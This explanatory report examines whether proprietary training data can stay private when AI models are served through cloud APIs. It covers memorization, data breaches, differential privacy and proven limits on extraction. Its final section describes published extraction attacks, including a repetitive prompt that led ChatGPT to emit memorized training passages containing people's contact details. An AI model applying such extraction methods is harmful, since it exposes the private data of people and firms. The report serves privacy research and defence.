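# Whether proprietary training data can be kept private when AI services are offered through cloud APIs

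## What data a cloud AI service holds and what keeping it private means

Most of the leading AI models are commercial services. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model on data that it does not publish, keeps the model on its own or rented computers, and charges customers to send requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). Customers receive the model's answers but never the model itself. Proprietary training data is the part of a model's training data that its holder does not publish. Whether it stays private depends on how much of it remains in the model, who else holds copies, and what "private" is taken to mean.

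### Training, weights and memorization

A language model is a very large network of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Anyone with the file of weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so for practical purposes the weights are the model. Training sets the weights. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable.

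The first and largest stage of this work is pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes it as weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, over billions or trillions of examples. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which partly explains why firms guard what went into it. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing the training on smaller, chosen datasets. A business can also do this, for example by training a general model further on a large collection of X-ray images. Fine-tuning uses the same mechanism as pre-training, but the dataset is small by comparison, the training usually passes over it several times, and little or no later training dilutes its effect.

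A file of weights holds no searchable copy of the training text, but a model can still memorize passages. If training raises the probability of the right next token often enough for the same passage, the model may produce that passage word for word when a user types its opening. Repetition is the best-known cause, though the repeated text need not be identical, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models. The survey also reports that models memorize simple, predictable text more easily than irregular text.

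Researchers disagree about how much this matters for the enormous datasets used in pre-training. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position* that other researchers have overstated the danger. They interpret the experiments as showing that passages occurring fewer than four times in the training data pose no significant risk, and that the main risk comes from fine-tuning, which makes repeated passes over small datasets. One of their own figures raises doubts about this. They cite a count of about 12,000 working passwords and API keys in a single archive of Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages that many developers train on, and 63% of those secrets appeared on more than one page. A random-looking key is harder to memorize than a line of prose, but repetition makes it easier, and leaking a password even once is enough to cause harm.

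### What passes through an API

A customer sends a prompt, perhaps with documents attached. The provider runs the model to get a probability for each possible next token, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The customer then gets the answer. Some services also return a few of the probabilities, or let the customer adjust how the software picks tokens.

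*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) compares what several APIs expose. For GPT-5, OpenAI offers neither token probabilities nor control over how tokens are picked. Anthropic allows some control for its Claude models but returns no probabilities. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's older GPT-4 allow control and return the twenty most likely tokens with their probabilities. Someone who sees only text must send the same prompt many times to estimate how likely the model is to produce a given passage, while someone who also sees the probabilities can often get part of that estimate from a single response.

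Publishing the weights removes all these limits. Anyone who downloads them can compute the exact probability of every token in any text, run as many prompts as their hardware allows, and remove any filter, all without leaving a log for the developer. A developer that sells API access can still tighten its filters, monitor use, cut off a customer or shut down the service. After releasing the weights it can do none of this, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out, and it cannot undo the release. Publishing the dataset exposes the most, because outsiders can then read the data directly. Those who have only the model get fragments, and cannot always tell a memorized sentence from one the model made up.

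The API protects the developer's data but not the customer's. A firm that uses an API sends every prompt to someone else's computers, whereas a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't have to share its prompts with anyone.

### Three bodies of data

The largest body of data is the developer's own training corpus. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI drew on Common Crawl and other public datasets, its own web crawler, unpublished data from third parties, text generated by its earlier models, and examples of office work that it and its vendors created with experienced professionals. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists broadly similar sources, plus printed texts that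 the company acquired. Much of such a corpus consists of pages that are individually public, but the selection and filtering are secret, as is any data the developer licensed, commissioned or collected from its users.

A business may also supply data to adapt a model. It uploads files, the provider runs the extra training, known as fine-tuning, and the business uses the resulting model through the same kind of API. OpenAI promises business customers that nobody else will be able to use their custom models. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, hosts other developers' models on a service named Bedrock, and promises in *Encryption of custom models* to use a client's fine-tuning data only for fine-tuning. The developer of a model on Bedrock has no access to the accounts in which AWS runs it, so the client trusts AWS more than the developer. OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. It closed self-serve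 fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already made will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models they are built on, so the privacy of the data in them will remain a concern for some time.

Finally, a provider holds what its customers type and upload. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set. It does not train on API data unless the customer agrees. It may train on conversations in the ChatGPT app unless the user opts out, and the GPT-6 Astra summary confirms that user data of this sort went into the model. Once a conversation is in the training corpus, the provider can delete the stored record but cannot easily remove the conversation's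 faint influence on the weights.

### How the data can get out

Most people think of training data as leaking through a model's outputs. An attacker needs only an ordinary account and well-chosen prompts to extract it this way. The model also sometimes reproduces a training passage for a user who isn't looking for it but happens to type the words that come before it.

Data can also leak from storage, which better model training can't prevent. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could access. It held over a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. Mireshghallah and Li list it among several such breaches. A customer's main protection is for the provider to store less data. Under zero data retention, the provider promises not to store prompts and responses after processing them.

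Companies may also disclose data, either under legal compulsion or by choice. In May 2025 a US federal court hearing The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve user conversations, including ones that users had deleted. The order did not make the conversations public, but lawyers can later demand material that has been preserved. Developers can also share data voluntarily. OpenAI has offered free usage to app developers who share their API traffic with it, and a person using such an app usually has no way to find out.

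Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have divided their effort badly among these routes. They sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025, and 48.4% dealt with training data leaking through outputs. Another 43.6% dealt with the exposure of users' chats, but tended to focus on private or decentralised computation, which is little help to someone whose provider stores everything centrally or must obey a court order. Their criticism is fair as far as present harm goes. Outputs still deserve close study because nobody can remove a passage from a finished model as quickly as an engineer can close an open database, which can be done in an afternoon.

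### Three meanings of "private"

Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a hosted model on 20,000 contracts it has drafted, and offers the result to its clients as a drafting assistant. The partners want the contracts to stay private, which could mean at least three different things.

They could mean that nobody can get the model to output a passage from a contract. Liu and colleagues define this precisely as inextractability. A service has level *b* inextractability for passages of a given length if even the best-placed attacker would need, on average, at least 2<sup>*b*</sup> queries to obtain any protected passage of that length. The attacker may need only one query at level 0 but needs about a billion at level 30.

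Or they could mean that nobody can tell whose contracts the firm used. A company with a copy of an old acquisition agreement might want to know who drafted it. It could check whether the firm's model gives the agreement's odd wording a much higher probability than the base model does. If so, the firm probably had that agreement in its files, which would reveal a client relationship meant to be confidential, even though the model had not output any of the agreement's text. Testing whether a document you already have was in the training data is called membership inference. The standard defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what training produces.

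The two tests come apart because they measure different quantities. Recovering a passage depends on how probable the passage is, full stop. Detecting a record depends on how far training *raised* that probability. Some invented figures for two clauses in the firm's contracts make this concrete:

| Clause | Probability from the base model | Probability from the firm's model | Can an outsider recover it? | Can an outsider detect it? |
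|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard clause on governing law | 40% | 44% | Yes, in two or three tries | Hardly: the probability barely moved |
| Payment formula from one acquisition | 1 in a million billion | 1 in a billion | Not in practice | Yes, in principle: it is a million times likelier |

The governing-law clause would not concern the firm, since half the profession uses it. A publisher would still worry about a famous novel, because the text is under copyright even though it is widely known. The payment formula is more worrying for lawyers, because a firm that had tested only for recoverable passages would have declared it safe. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, protection of either kind does not guarantee the other.

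The partners might also care less about the documents than about the skill the model learned from them. A rival firm could subscribe to the assistant, ask it a few thousand drafting questions, and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and it can take very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones. The rival could copy much of the firm's drafting skill without ever seeing a contract or identifying a client. Accordingly, Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, put the copying of models in a separate class from attacks that recover or detect training data. They add that a successful copy can help an attacker get to the data. The rival can probe its own copy as much as it likes without anyone watching.

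All of this concerns the assistant's answers. But if the host leaves the 20,000 uploaded contracts on an open server, they are no longer private in any sense, however well the model performs.

### What secrecy costs

Keeping a training corpus secret protects the developer's investment in it and gives some protection to the people whose messages, photographs and medical histories it contains. It also prevents those people from finding out that their data is in it. A novelist who suspects that a developer trained on her books can hardly object, ask for payment or demand removal until she knows.

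European law tries to give the novelist some help. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content so that people can exercise their rights over copyright and personal data, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The summaries so far give little detail. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, August 2026) reviews the 39 summaries that the Dublin research group could find. It grades 38 of them, mostly at C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness. The official template asks for the domains that a developer crawled, but no developer named specific websites. OpenAI says the unpublished data it obtained from third parties spans "a diverse set of domains and contexts", and Anthropic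 says its own spans "diverse domains and content types", neither of which would help the novelist.

Developers have some good reasons not to disclose their training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that trade secrets sometimes justify limits on disclosure, but notes that these limits hamper independent research. A detailed list of sources would also help attackers, who need candidate texts to test. The test that exposes the law firm's client is also the one the novelist would like to run on a developer's model. If the developer trains its model so that nobody can detect any single record, the client is protected but the novelist can't check for herself. She then depends on what the developer chooses to publish, or on a court ordering it to open its records.

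## What can be proved about leakage through an API

A developer can attack its own model and fix whatever leaks, but that rules out only the attacks it tried. A proof also covers attacks nobody has thought of. Researchers have proved results about both differential privacy and inextractability for models behind an API.

### Differential privacy

Training involves random choices, so the same dataset can produce many slightly different models. Call the training procedure *M*, and take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except for one record. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

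Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Under differential privacy, one record can make any outcome at most e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely, plus a small allowance δ (delta). The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) illustrates an epsilon of 0.1 with a population count, where any given total is at most 1.1 times as likely with Alice's record in the data as without it. The factor is 2.7 at an epsilon of 1, 7.4 at 2 and about 22,000 at 10.

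Delta is roughly the probability that this limit fails. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, prefer a delta smaller than one divided by the number of records. With a larger delta, a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full could qualify as differentially private.

*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) converts epsilon into a limit on an attacker's chance of guessing correctly. Suppose the attacker knows every other record and must decide between two equally likely possibilities for the last one. Access to the model can raise the attacker's chance of being right from 50% to at most e<sup>ε</sup>/(e<sup>ε</sup> + 1), which is 73% at an epsilon of 1, 88% at 2 and 99.97% at 8.

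The guarantee holds even against someone who has the weights, knows exactly how the training worked and controls the rest of the data, which is much more than an API customer has. Additional queries don't weaken it, because every answer comes from a model that already satisfies the definition.

### Training with clipping and noise

In ordinary training, the software takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing which way and how much to change each weight to make the correct next token more probable. The software averages the gradients and uses the result to adjust the weights. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and shift the weights strongly towards predicting that example.

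Abadi and colleagues limit each record's influence at every step of training, instead of training normally and then adding random noise to the finished weights. They explain that nobody has a good estimate of how far one record can move the final weights of a large network, and that enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

The software first picks a random batch, giving each example the same small chance of selection. It computes each example's gradient separately and clips it, shrinking any gradient longer than a set limit *C* to length *C*. If *C* is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and one of length 0.3 stays as it is. The software then adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise is proportional to *C*, the most any one example can add to the total, so it is large enough to mask that example's contribution.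 Finally, the software divides the total by the batch size and updates the weights. The noise doesn't grow with the batch, so a larger batch leaves less noise in the update.

Every step uses up some of the privacy budget, and a separate calculation keeps the running total. A better proof can make that total much smaller for the same run. Abadi and colleagues consider a run of 10,000 steps in which each batch holds 1% of the data, with a delta of 1 in 100,000. The best earlier theorem gives a total epsilon of 9.34, while their method gives 1.26 with the same noise. This lowers the factor e<sup>ε</sup> in the definition from about 11,000 to 3.5.

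A published epsilon is an upper bound on leakage, and the real leakage may be well below it. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) reports an audit that simulates attacks to estimate a lower bound on leakage. For a procedure with a proven epsilon of 1, the audit's estimate did not exceed 0.131 on any of 14 tasks. Better attacks might reveal more leakage, but they cannot exceed the proven bound if the software does what the proof assumes.

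### What counts as one record

The definition protects "one record", and whoever trains the model decides what a record is. *VaultGemma* (2025), for example, describes a Google language model with a billion weights, which at its release was the largest openly downloadable one trained with differential privacy from the start. The model's guarantee, an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about 1 in 9 billion, applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's software cut and packed documents to fit that length, so a long document became several records and several short ones could share a record.

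Google also included some documents in the training mix up to seven times, and its guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Under differential privacy, a limit of ε for one record becomes *k* times ε for *k* records together. Seven copies of a document that fits in one sequence therefore have a combined ε of 14, so their presence could make an outcome up to 1.2 million times as likely.

A fact leaks in the same way when it appears in many different documents. Suppose the law firm from the last section fine-tunes its assistant privately, with each contract as one record and an epsilon of 2, and one client's name appears in 300 contracts. The joint epsilon for the name is 600, which is too large to usefully limit what an attacker can learn about whether the firm acts for that client. More generally, Swanberg and colleagues state that the standard guarantee breaks down unless the records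 are independent of each other.

The firm could treat all of a client's contracts as a single record and clip their combined gradient. The client's name would then have the full protection of an epsilon of 2, unless it also appeared in other clients' papers. But this would reduce the dataset from 20,000 records to perhaps a few hundred, and noise does more damage to a small dataset. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats all of one person's data as a single record. This works for data from user accounts, but for pages collected from the web, nobody has a reliable list of which ones mention the same person.

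### The chance of reconstructing a secret

Detecting a record is one danger, but most people worry more about someone recovering its contents. Swanberg and colleagues prove a limit on that too. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the attacker's chance of guessing the secret without the model, and *p*<sub>1</sub> the chance with it. Then, in the simple form that Liu and colleagues use,

*p*<sub>1</sub> ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> / (e<sup>ε</sup> − 1 + 1/*p*<sub>0</sub>) + δ

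Leaving delta aside, this means the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, which is 7.4 at VaultGemma's epsilon of 2. If an attacker would guess a secret one time in a million without the model, that chance could rise to about 7 in a million. Boilerplate that the attacker would get right 40% of the time starts at odds of 2 to 3, which could rise to nearly 5 to 1, or 83%.

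The epsilon needed to protect a secret depends on how guessable the secret is. Swanberg and colleagues calculate, for several kinds of secret, the epsilon that limits an attacker's gain over plain guessing to 5% of the greatest possible gain. For a random nine-digit number, an epsilon of 17.8 is enough, though it would be useless against detection. Names in emails from the energy company Enron require 2.37, because an attacker can partly guess them from the surrounding text. Nine-digit passwords require 0.25, because so many people choose 123456789. Researchers often test for leaks by planting random numbers in the training data, and these results suggest that such tests understate the risk to secrets that are easier to guess, such as ordinary names and common passwords.

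Actual attacks have usually been less successful than the formula permits. When Swanberg and colleagues privately fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on 100 planted secrets, their attack at an epsilon of 10 recovered far fewer than an ideal attacker could. They also cite experiments in which reconstruction attacks failed against models with epsilons between a hundred and a billion. These failures are encouraging but don't prove that the data is safe, and Swanberg and colleagues warn against using their results as a general excuse for weaker protection. The formula also requires a value for *p*<sub>0</sub>, the chance that an informed outsider would guess the text, which nobody can estimate with confidence for a sentence of ordinary prose.

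### Why detection and extraction come apart

The reconstruction formula is also the basis of the proof, mentioned in the last section, that protection against detection and protection against extraction do not imply each other. Liu and colleagues measure detection by the attacker's advantage over a coin toss, which is at most (e<sup>ε</sup> − 1)/(e<sup>ε</sup> + 1). For extraction they use the ceiling on *p*<sub>1</sub> itself. With delta at zero, the ceiling on extraction is the higher of the two whenever

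*p*<sub>0</sub> > (e<sup>ε</sup> − 1) / (3e<sup>ε</sup> − 1)

The right-hand side never reaches one third, so if a text's prior is above one third, no epsilon will bring the extraction ceiling below the detection ceiling. For example, the firm's governing-law clause has a prior of 40%. With a very strict epsilon of 0.1, the attacker's advantage in detecting the clause is at most 5%, but the chance of extracting it can still be 42%. For rare text, the detection ceiling can be the higher one. With a prior of one in a million billion and an epsilon of 10, detection could be almost certain while the chance of extraction stays below one in ten billion. An actual model may be far below both ceilings.

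The distinction also explains why some experimenters found that the records easiest to detect are also the easiest to extract, while others found little connection. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails and scored each passage with four detection methods. Scores from methods that use the model's raw confidence in a passage correlated strongly with how easy the passage was to extract. The correlation was weaker for methods that correct for how predictable the passage was anyway, because the correction removes what makes a passage easy to extract.

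### Counting the attacker's queries

Inextractability measures extraction directly, as the average number of queries, 2<sup>*b*</sup>, that an attacker needs to extract a protected passage of *l* tokens. If *p* is the attacker's best chance of extracting the most vulnerable protected passage in a single query, then *b* = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, and the chance of success within *n* queries is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

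To find *p*, Liu and colleagues look at how highly the model ranks each token of the passage, given the tokens before it. Many APIs let a customer restrict the choice to the *k* most likely tokens and set a "temperature" that controls how evenly the software picks among them. Suppose the right token ranks fourth. With *k* at 4 and a very high temperature, the software picks almost evenly among four tokens, so the right one comes up about one time in four. No setting can raise its chance above one in four, because three other tokens are always at least as likely. The chance of getting the whole passage in one query is therefore at most 1/*r*<sub>1</sub> × 1/*r*<sub>2</sub> × … × 1/*r*<sub>*l*</sub>, where each *r* is the rank of one token.

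In a ten-token passage, eight tokens might rank first, one second and one fourth. An attacker can get the first-ranked tokens with certainty by setting *k* to 1. The other two contribute factors of 1/2 and 1/4, so the chance of getting the whole passage in one attempt is 1 in 8, and *b* is 3. After eight attempts, the chance of having the passage is about 66%.

A developer can do this calculation for its own data with little compute. One pass of the model over a document gives the rank of every token, which is enough to score every passage without generating any text. But the definition depends on the most exposed passage, so a single predictable line reduces *b* to 0 for the whole dataset. Liu and colleagues mostly report the share of passages below a given level, which is more informative.

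An attacker who will accept any protected passage has an easier job than one who wants a particular passage. If there are *M* protected passages, the level can drop by as much as log<sub>2</sub> *M*. If the firm's 20,000 contracts average 5,000 tokens each, they contain about 100 million overlapping passages, and log<sub>2</sub> of 100 million is 26.6. A level of 30, or about a billion queries for one particular passage, then guarantees a level of only 3.4 for any passage, or about 11 queries. The level would drop by the full 26.6 only if every passage were as exposed as the worst one and a single prompt worked for all of them. Still, a developer who wants the chance of any leak in one query to be below one in a million has to aim for a level of about 47.

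The attacker in this calculation is much stronger than any real one because it already has the complete text, knows the rank of each correct token and changes the settings to suit each token. Commercial services allow less. Liu and colleagues add Microsoft's Azure version of the OpenAI service to the APIs compared in the last section. It returns five probabilities per token and has adjustable settings.

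In another respect, the proof may assume too weak an attacker. It covers every choice of settings, but it assumes that the prompt is the text preceding the passage in the original document. Liu and colleagues support this assumption with an experiment on 200 Enron passages, in which prompts optimised with hundreds of extra queries barely beat the original 50 preceding tokens. This is good evidence about GPT-2, but it doesn't prove that no better prompt exists for a larger model. The minimum number of queries is therefore proved only for attackers who use the preceding text as their prompt.

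The guarantee also does not cover near-copies, because the number of possible paraphrases has no practical limit. Liu and colleagues show that a large enough improvement for the exact text also makes similar texts less likely on average. They assume that similar texts have similar probabilities, which held for most of the pairs they checked.

### What the measure finds in open models

Liu and colleagues needed full access to the models, so they used open ones. They tested GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on the Enron emails, and tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on web text and books of the kind used in pre-training. For many ten-token passages of web text, someone guessing with a different language model would have needed around a thousand attempts, while someone with access to Llama would have needed only one or two.

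Repetitive material, such as form emails and standard notices, was especially exposed. So was highly distinctive text, which has few plausible continuations once the model is given the opening. Developers commonly delete near-duplicates so that each passage appears less often in training, but Liu and colleagues warn that aggressive deletion can leave the remaining text more distinctive and so more exposed in the worst case. They also found that some passages outside the training data were easy to extract, so being able to extract a passage doesn't prove that the developer trained on it.

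The largest improvement came from further training. Liu and colleagues took a collection of books as the protected data and counted a passage as extractable if its level was below 32, or about four billion queries. By that generous standard, 20% of passages were extractable from the original Llama model. Other researchers had put a version of the model through two more stages of training, one to make it follow instructions and another to discourage it from repeating its training text word for word. For that version, 0.4% of passages were extractable, and limiting the probabilities that the API returns reduced this to 0.03%. These measurements cover only one model and one set of books. There is no proof that either stage of training prevents leakage, and the passages may still be in the weights but ranked lower.

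Fine-tuning GPT-2 with differentially private noise reduced the share of Enron passages that could be extracted, but lowering epsilon brought little further reduction, especially for ten-token passages. This fits the theory, since many short passages in business email are easy to guess even without access to the model, and no choice of epsilon can make them harder to guess.

### Whether accurate models have to memorize

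In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman, a computer scientist then at Google, gave a reason to doubt that better training methods could remove memorization without making models less accurate. He considers models that sort examples into classes, such as photographs of birds by species. Real datasets have a long tail, meaning that a few kinds of example are common and a great many are rare. Many kinds of picture will therefore appear exactly once in a dataset of *n* photographs.

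Some of these single examples are outliers that will never recur. Others belong to kinds that make up roughly one in *n* of all pictures, and a model that has learned the right label for one of them will do better on the rest of its kind. No algorithm can tell from a single example which sort it has. A model that ignores them all will mislabel pictures of the recurring kinds, and there are enough of those to noticeably lower its accuracy. The most accurate strategy is therefore to memorize every label, including those of the outliers.

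In Feldman's definition, a model has memorized an example's label if it predicts the label well after training on the example and would be unlikely to do so otherwise. He proves that when an example is the only one of its kind in the dataset, failing to fit it adds a calculable amount to the model's error. In his illustration there are 50,000 kinds of example and a dataset of the same size, and the most common kind is twice as frequent as the next, three times as frequent as the one after, and so on. About 17% of the dataset then consists of examples that are the only one of their kind, and failing to fit them lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points, when the best achievable error is around 15%. Differential privacy with a small epsilon makes the model behave almost the same with or without any one example, so it prevents this kind of memorization and necessarily lowers accuracy, mostly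 for rare groups.

Remembering a label is very different from remembering a document. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) partly close this gap in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*. They construct tasks, including a simplified version of next-token prediction, in which each rare kind of example mixes a meaningful pattern with irrelevant detail. A learner that has seen only one example of a kind can't tell the pattern from the detail, so any sufficiently accurate model has to store nearly everything about a large share of such examples. The proof assumes that the different kinds are unrelated, which is a big simplification for language. It also doesn't establish whether an outsider could extract the stored information in a reasonable time, though they did recover examples from small networks that they had trained on artificial data.

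Having more examples of each kind reduces the need to memorize. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, prove that in one basic task the amount a model must memorize falls in proportion to the number of examples. In the task of Brown and colleagues, it falls about fourfold with each additional example. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. According to *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026), compressing a model in a suitably random way can make memorization avoidable even when it was unavoidable in the model's original form.

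It is uncertain how much of this applies to real language models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, questions whether the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. Experimental results are mixed. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) lists studies that link memorization in language models to worse logic, mathematics and coding, and others that find it harmless or helpful. There is still a convincing theoretical case that forgetting reduces accuracy on whatever occurs only once or twice in the training data, which in a company's files is often the confidential part. But a model can hold a detail in its weights without the API ever revealing it, so an accurate service does not necessarily leak.

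### What private training costs

When a model is trained from scratch, the noise added for privacy changes how large the model should be and how much extra computation helps. McKenna and colleagues trained models ranging up to 778 million weights and found that, for a given amount of computation, the best size under differential privacy is usually at least ten times smaller than without it. More computation sometimes brings almost no improvement unless the developer also finds more data or accepts a larger epsilon. Google applied these findings to VaultGemma, which it trained on batches of about 518,000 sequences, or some 530 million tokens per weight update.

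Google then tested for memorized text by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50, allowing for small differences. Every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some of its training text in this test, but *VaultGemma* reports that the new model reproduced none. That is better than the guarantee required, since an epsilon of 2 would have allowed the model to repeat boilerplate.

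But the model is much weaker than its ordinary counterpart. Google describes it as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often it gets facts wrong. Each model wrote encyclopedia articles, and software checked every claim against the real article.

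| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, same size, no privacy | GPT-2, from 2019 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | *VaultGemma* |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | *VaultGemma* |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | *VaultGemma* |
| Claims in articles about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 | Ramesh and colleagues |
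| Claims in articles about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 | Ramesh and colleagues |

The science articles date from after 2020, so GPT-2 cannot have seen them. VaultGemma probably trained on them but did no better as a result.

Fine-tuning with differential privacy reduces a model's quality less than private training from scratch, because the model has already learned the language and most common facts. *PrivMedChat* (2026) evaluates a medical chatbot by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts real text. Ordinary fine-tuning cut perplexity from 37.3 to 20.0, and private fine-tuning cut it to between 24 and 25. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), GPT-2 privately fine-tuned on clinical notes reached a perplexity of 26.6 at an epsilon of 6.4 and 33.1 at 0.2. It predicted its training notes almost no better than notes it had not been trained on, as expected from the privacy guarantee.

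But perplexity is a poor guide to accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on Wikipedia articles about AI products that came out after its original training. The privately fine-tuned versions often had lower perplexity than the ordinarily fine-tuned ones but got more facts wrong. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims about these products were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning gave 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at the stricter epsilon of 8, where the model had learned essentially nothing about the new products. Human checkers also found more errors in the private model's articles. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise spreads the model's probabilities over more tokens, which makes it more likely to pick wrong ones. The reports of only modest harm to the medical models may therefore be too optimistic,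 since a doctor needs correct statements more than fluent ones.

A further experiment, by Ramesh and colleagues, tested how often a fact must occur before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented statements about the capitals of fictional places, going over the data 15 times. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at 13 or below it didn't learn even those facts. The formal guarantee doesn't protect a fact repeated that often, but the noise still kept the model from learning it. The experiment used a small model and only five facts at each frequency, and a larger dataset would dilute the noise, so the exact thresholds will not apply to a system like VaultGemma.

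Private fine-tuning protects a firm's own files but not the data that the base model had already memorized, and *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. The choice of base model can, however, make private fine-tuning work better. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, from October 2026, uses part of the private data, under the same privacy limit, to choose which public datasets the base model should learn from. On the Enron emails, this improved the final model more than keeping that data for fine-tuning.

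## Experiments that recovered training text from commercial models

Experiments complement the upper bounds on leakage proved in the last section by giving a lower bound, since a model can leak at least as much text as researchers have extracted from it. Since 2020, several teams have attacked models whose developers kept the training data secret, so they also had to show that the text they recovered came from the training data.

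### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that a language model can leak individual passages of its training data even if it memorizes little on average. Many researchers at the time believed that models trained on very large datasets did not leak such passages. These models predict new text almost as well as their training text, which suggested that they had memorized little. The paper describes an attack on GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages and released without the dataset.

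The researchers generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 samples to which the model gave an unusually high probability compared with other measures. They searched the web for these samples, and OpenAI helped them check the results against the training data. More than 600 samples were word-for-word copies. One contained a person's name, postal address, email address, and phone and fax numbers. Some of the copied text appeared in only one training document, though possibly many times within it.

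The 2020 attack on GPT-2 probably worked far better than anyone could tell at the time, because checking its output by hand was slow. The confirmed passages amounted to about 0.00001% of the training data, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They automated the check by merging four public collections of training text into a searchable nine-terabyte archive. They counted a match only if at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 38 words, were identical. They chose that length after comparing recent news articles with an older training set. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. In a billion tokens of GPT-2's output, they found about 166,000 different 50-token passages that matched the archive.

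The researchers then tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, whose training data and weights were both secret. When they prompted it with random snippets of text, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to passages identified as training text. But an unusual, repetitive prompt made the model drop its conversational style and produce text like that on ordinary web pages, and it then emitted training text about 150 times as often.

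Queries costing $200 recovered more than 10,000 different training passages. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 passages, at less than a cent each. The longest was over 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service. The recovered text also included poems, computer code and the contact details of dozens of people.

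The total amount of training text that could be extracted from ChatGPT is unknown. Over 93% of the recovered passages had appeared only once, so further queries would have kept producing new ones. A statistical estimate gave a minimum of 1.5 million passages of 50 tokens. Nasr and colleagues also compared ChatGPT with an open model that they had queried much more heavily, and estimated hundreds of millions of passages, or about a gigabyte of text. This second estimate assumes that the two models behave alike, and is little more than an informed guess.

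The researchers told OpenAI about the weakness in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The 2025 paper reports that this attack no longer works, but that the general problem remains. The same approach had failed on GPT-4. Running it on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $113 and recovered text from only 23 documents. An attack through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, covered in the next section, did work on GPT-4.

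### Whole books from four commercial models

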